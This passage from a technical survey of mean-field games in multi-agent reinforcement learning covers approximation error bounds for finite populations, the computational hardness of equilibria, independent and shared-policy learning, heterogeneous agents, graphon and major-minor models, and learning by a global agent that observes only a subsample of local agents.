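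An infinite population stays evenly split forever, and the only equilibrium is to choose both actions equally often. With a million agents, however, a typical random imbalance puts 50.05% of them on one side. Without further noise, this share grows to 50.25%, 51.25%, 56.25%, 81% and then 100% in five rounds of two steps each. Once everyone is on the same side, an agent that still chooses both actions equally often loses a lot of reward, and the amount it could gain by changing its policy grows with every remaining step.

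Adding agents only delays this, and each extra round of delay requires about 25 times as many agents. The theorem gives a more conservative bound. Every agent can gain an amount proportional to $H$ unless $N$ is at least of order $2^H$, which is about $10^9$ at $H=30$.

The proof also implies that the finite game has a good policy that doesn't change over time. Its possible gain per step is at most of order $\log_2 N/H$, which is small in a long game. Solving the mean-field game doesn't produce this policy, because the crowding that makes it good never occurs in an infinite population.

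A similar construction shows that in stationary games with discounting, the gain can be at least of order $N^{\log_2\gamma}$ for any discount factor $\gamma$ above about 0.71. With a million agents, this factor is 0.12 at $\gamma=0.9$ but 0.82 at $\gamma=0.99$, where reducing it to 0.5 would take about $6\times10^{20}$ agents. The table summarises the bounds, ignoring constants.

| Game | Population update | Possible gain |
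|---|---|---|
| $H$ steps | $L=1$ | at most $H^3/\sqrt N$ |
| $H$ steps | any other $L$ | at most $H^2(1-L^H)/\big((1-L)\sqrt N\big)$ |
| $H$ steps | worst case | at least $H$, unless $N\ge 2^H$ |
| Discounted | never increases distances | at most $1/\big((1-\gamma)^3\sqrt N\big)$ |
| Discounted | worst case | at least $N^{\log_2\gamma}$ |

The upper bound for discounted games is also weak when $\gamma$ is high. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a million agents, the bound is 1,000, although no agent's discounted return can exceed 100 if rewards are at most 1.

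### Finding the mean-field solution can be as hard as solving a finite game

A mean-field game replaces many agents with one, but this does not always make an equilibrium easier to compute. Yardim, Goldman and He proved that three problems are PPAD-complete, and so as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general finite game:

- In a stationary game, find a population that a given policy leaves almost unchanged. The agents make no choices here, so the difficulty comes entirely from transitions that depend on the population.
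- In a game with two steps, find an approximate equilibrium. The population does not affect the transitions, and the rewards combine population shares by arithmetic, maximums and minimums.
- Do the same when the rewards are linear in the population. This result allows the required accuracy to vary with the problem, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ remains possible.

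The proof for linear rewards turns any two-player matrix game into a mean-field game. Half the agents start as row players and half as column players. In the first step, each agent picks an action and moves to a state that represents that action. In the second step, it receives the action's expected payoff against the distribution of actions in the other half. An equilibrium of the mean-field game therefore gives an equilibrium of the matrix game. Agents can have different roles under the same rules because each agent's role is part of its state.

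How well a mean-field solution fits the finite game is thus separate from how hard it is to compute. If the population does not affect the transitions, the errors do not grow exponentially, but finding an equilibrium can still be hard. Monotonicity makes it easier. In the construction above, if the matrix game is zero-sum, the sum in the Lasry–Lions condition is zero, so the mean-field game is monotone.

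### How much the worst cases matter

The two-room game is unusual because a tiny majority soon attracts everyone. Many standard test games, including beach bars and simple crowd models, avoid this problem because their transitions do not depend on the population. These games are easier to solve if they are also monotone.

Errors can also grow in more realistic games, though perhaps only for a while. In the epidemic game that Guo and Laurière describe, a healthy agent that socialises catches the disease with probability $w$ times the infected share, and an infected agent recovers with probability $p$. Suppose everyone socialises, $w=0.9$ and $p=0.3$. Early in the outbreak, the infected share grows by 60% per step, and so do chance differences in the number of first cases. The outbreak levels off once two thirds of the population are infected, and small deviations from that level shrink to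 40% of their size at each step. A mean-field solution may therefore predict the timing of a small outbreak poorly but its later level well.

Without monotonicity, guarantees for stationary games usually require strong regularisation, which introduces a bias that adding agents does not remove. In the two-place game, softmax with a temperature of 0.1 leaves an exploitability of 0.02, about 17 times the 0.0012 that comes from having only 100 agents.

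### Independent learning with $N$ agents

Most algorithms for mean-field games need a simulator that can set the population to any distribution. Yardim, Cayci and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games*, instead let $N$ agents learn from a single continuous run of the finite game. Each agent sees only its own states, actions and rewards, and repeats two steps:

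1. It keeps its policy fixed and estimates its $Q$-values, waiting several time steps between updates so that the population can settle.
2. In every state $s$, it changes its policy to the distribution $u$ that maximises
$$\sum_a u(a)\,q(s,a)+h(u)-\frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert u-\pi(\cdot\mid s)\rVert^2,$$
where $q$ contains the estimated values and $h$ is a regulariser such as entropy.

This resembles magnetic mirror descent, except that it replaces the divergence from the current policy with a squared distance. All agents follow the same rule, but they must agree on the number of rounds and update at the same time.

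Every agent's policy ends up within $\varepsilon$ of the regularised equilibrium, plus an error of order $1/\sqrt N$. If a central controller gives all agents the same policy, this takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ time steps. Independent learners need about $1/\varepsilon^{2+a}$, where $a$ depends on the game and is zero only if the game is smooth enough. The proof requires the extra time because random differences between the agents' experiences make their policies drift apart, whereas they are all the same in the mean-field equilibrium.

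The theorem assumes that $L$ is below 1, that agents keep trying every action and that they can reach every state from any starting point. The regularisation must also be strong enough to make the policy update a contraction, so the agents cannot reach the original equilibrium by gradually removing it. The researchers left open whether a moving reference policy, as in R-NaD, could remove the bias.

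### Agents that are only roughly alike

Drivers or firms are rarely identical. Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore build a mean-field game from any finite game by averaging the agents' rewards and transitions, and over every way of swapping the other agents. Let $\alpha$ be the largest difference between any agent's actual transition probabilities and the averaged ones, and $\beta$ the largest difference in rewards. If all agents use the averaged game's equilibrium policy, the possible gain is of order

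$$\frac{H^2(1-L^H)}{1-L}\Big(\frac1{\sqrt N}+\alpha\Big)+\beta H.$$

Every finite game has some $\alpha\le2$ and $\beta\le1$, so the bound is useful only if both are small. Unlike the sampling error, the errors from $\alpha$ and $\beta$ do not shrink as the population grows. Differences in transitions may be worse than differences in rewards, because their effects can compound.

The agents do not need to construct the averaged game. They can all follow one policy, estimate its values from play in the finite game and improve it by mirror descent with an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$. In monotone games, this takes about $1/\varepsilon^6$ sampled games, regardless of $N$, and the average policy has an exploitability of order

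$$\frac{\varepsilon+\alpha+\beta+1/\sqrt N}{\tau}+\tau.$$

A small $\tau$ reduces the bias but magnifies all the other errors. Even with identical agents and unlimited samples, the error at the best $\tau$ is of order $N^{-1/4}$, so halving the error requires 16 times as many agents.

Yardim and He also measured exploitability directly in two finite games. One was a ten-step version of rock-paper-scissors with 2,000 agents whose rewards differed by about 0.1. The other was a 20-step epidemic with 1,000 agents who differed in their susceptibility, recovery rates and dislike of isolation. In both games, the shared policy quickly reached low exploitability. Independent learners, each with its own policy, had difficulty converging, even though separate policies could in principle fit the differences between agents. Learning a shared policy was 60% faster.

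These measurements are more informative than the bound. For the rock-paper-scissors game, the bound's sampling term alone is about 22 at $L=1$, ignoring constants, but an agent's total reward cannot exceed 10. In a third game, 1,000 simulated taxis trained with PPO earned more with a shared network than with separate networks or a network that also received each taxi's identity, but this comparison did not measure exploitability.

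### Networks, types and dominant agents

Other models build the differences between agents into the mean-field game. A multi-population model divides the agents into a few types and treats agents of the same type as identical, which leaves fewer agents to average over within each type. If 1,000 agents belong to ten equally common types, each type has only 100 members, and its average fluctuates about three times as much as the average over the whole population.

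Graphon games allow a continuous range of types. Each agent has a label between 0 and 1, and a function $W(x,y)$, the graphon, gives the influence of agents with label $y$ on an agent with label $x$, so each agent responds to its own weighted average of the population. Mirror descent has convergence guarantees in monotone graphon games. But Yardim and He point out that these games still require a kind of exact symmetry, since the labels must follow a fixed distribution and $W(x,y)$ must equal $W(y,x)$. Graphon games can also be rewritten as ordinary mean-field games.

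These results don't help if one agent, such as a government or a dominant firm, affects everyone. The bound for roughly similar agents assumes that each agent's influence on any other is at most of order $1/N$. Otherwise, $L$ can grow with the population. Major-minor games model the dominant agent separately. Its random choices affect the whole population at once, much like common noise, so the other agents' policies need to respond to its state.

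### Observing only a sample of the population

Even a dominant agent may be unable to observe every other agent. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) studies a cooperative game with one global agent and $n$ identical local agents, such as a coordinator and a swarm of robots. At each step, the global agent sees its own state and those of $k$ randomly chosen local agents. Each local agent sees its own state and the global agent's. The team's reward is a global reward plus the average of the local agents' rewards.

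The two sides take turns learning. The global agent finds a near-best response to the local policy in a simulated system with only $k$ local agents, and the local agents then learn a shared response to the global policy. They adopt a new policy only if its estimated value is clearly higher, and stop when neither side finds such an improvement. Since the reward is shared, every accepted change raises the potential.

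The result is an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of order $1/\sqrt k$, up to logarithmic factors, where $k$ is the sample size. It is an equilibrium only among policies that respect the limits on observation, and it may be far from the team's best outcome. The error bound does not depend on the population size $n$, so a larger population does not require a larger $k$. But increasing $k$ increases the number of training samples needed, which grows as $k^{14.5}$ with five local states.

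The bound's constants are also large. Suppose rewards are at most 1, $\gamma=0.9$, each local agent has five states and the global agent has four actions. The bound then falls below 10, the highest possible return, only when $k$ exceeds about 80,000. Anand and Karmarkar focus mainly on theory, but they also simulated the control of multiple robots.
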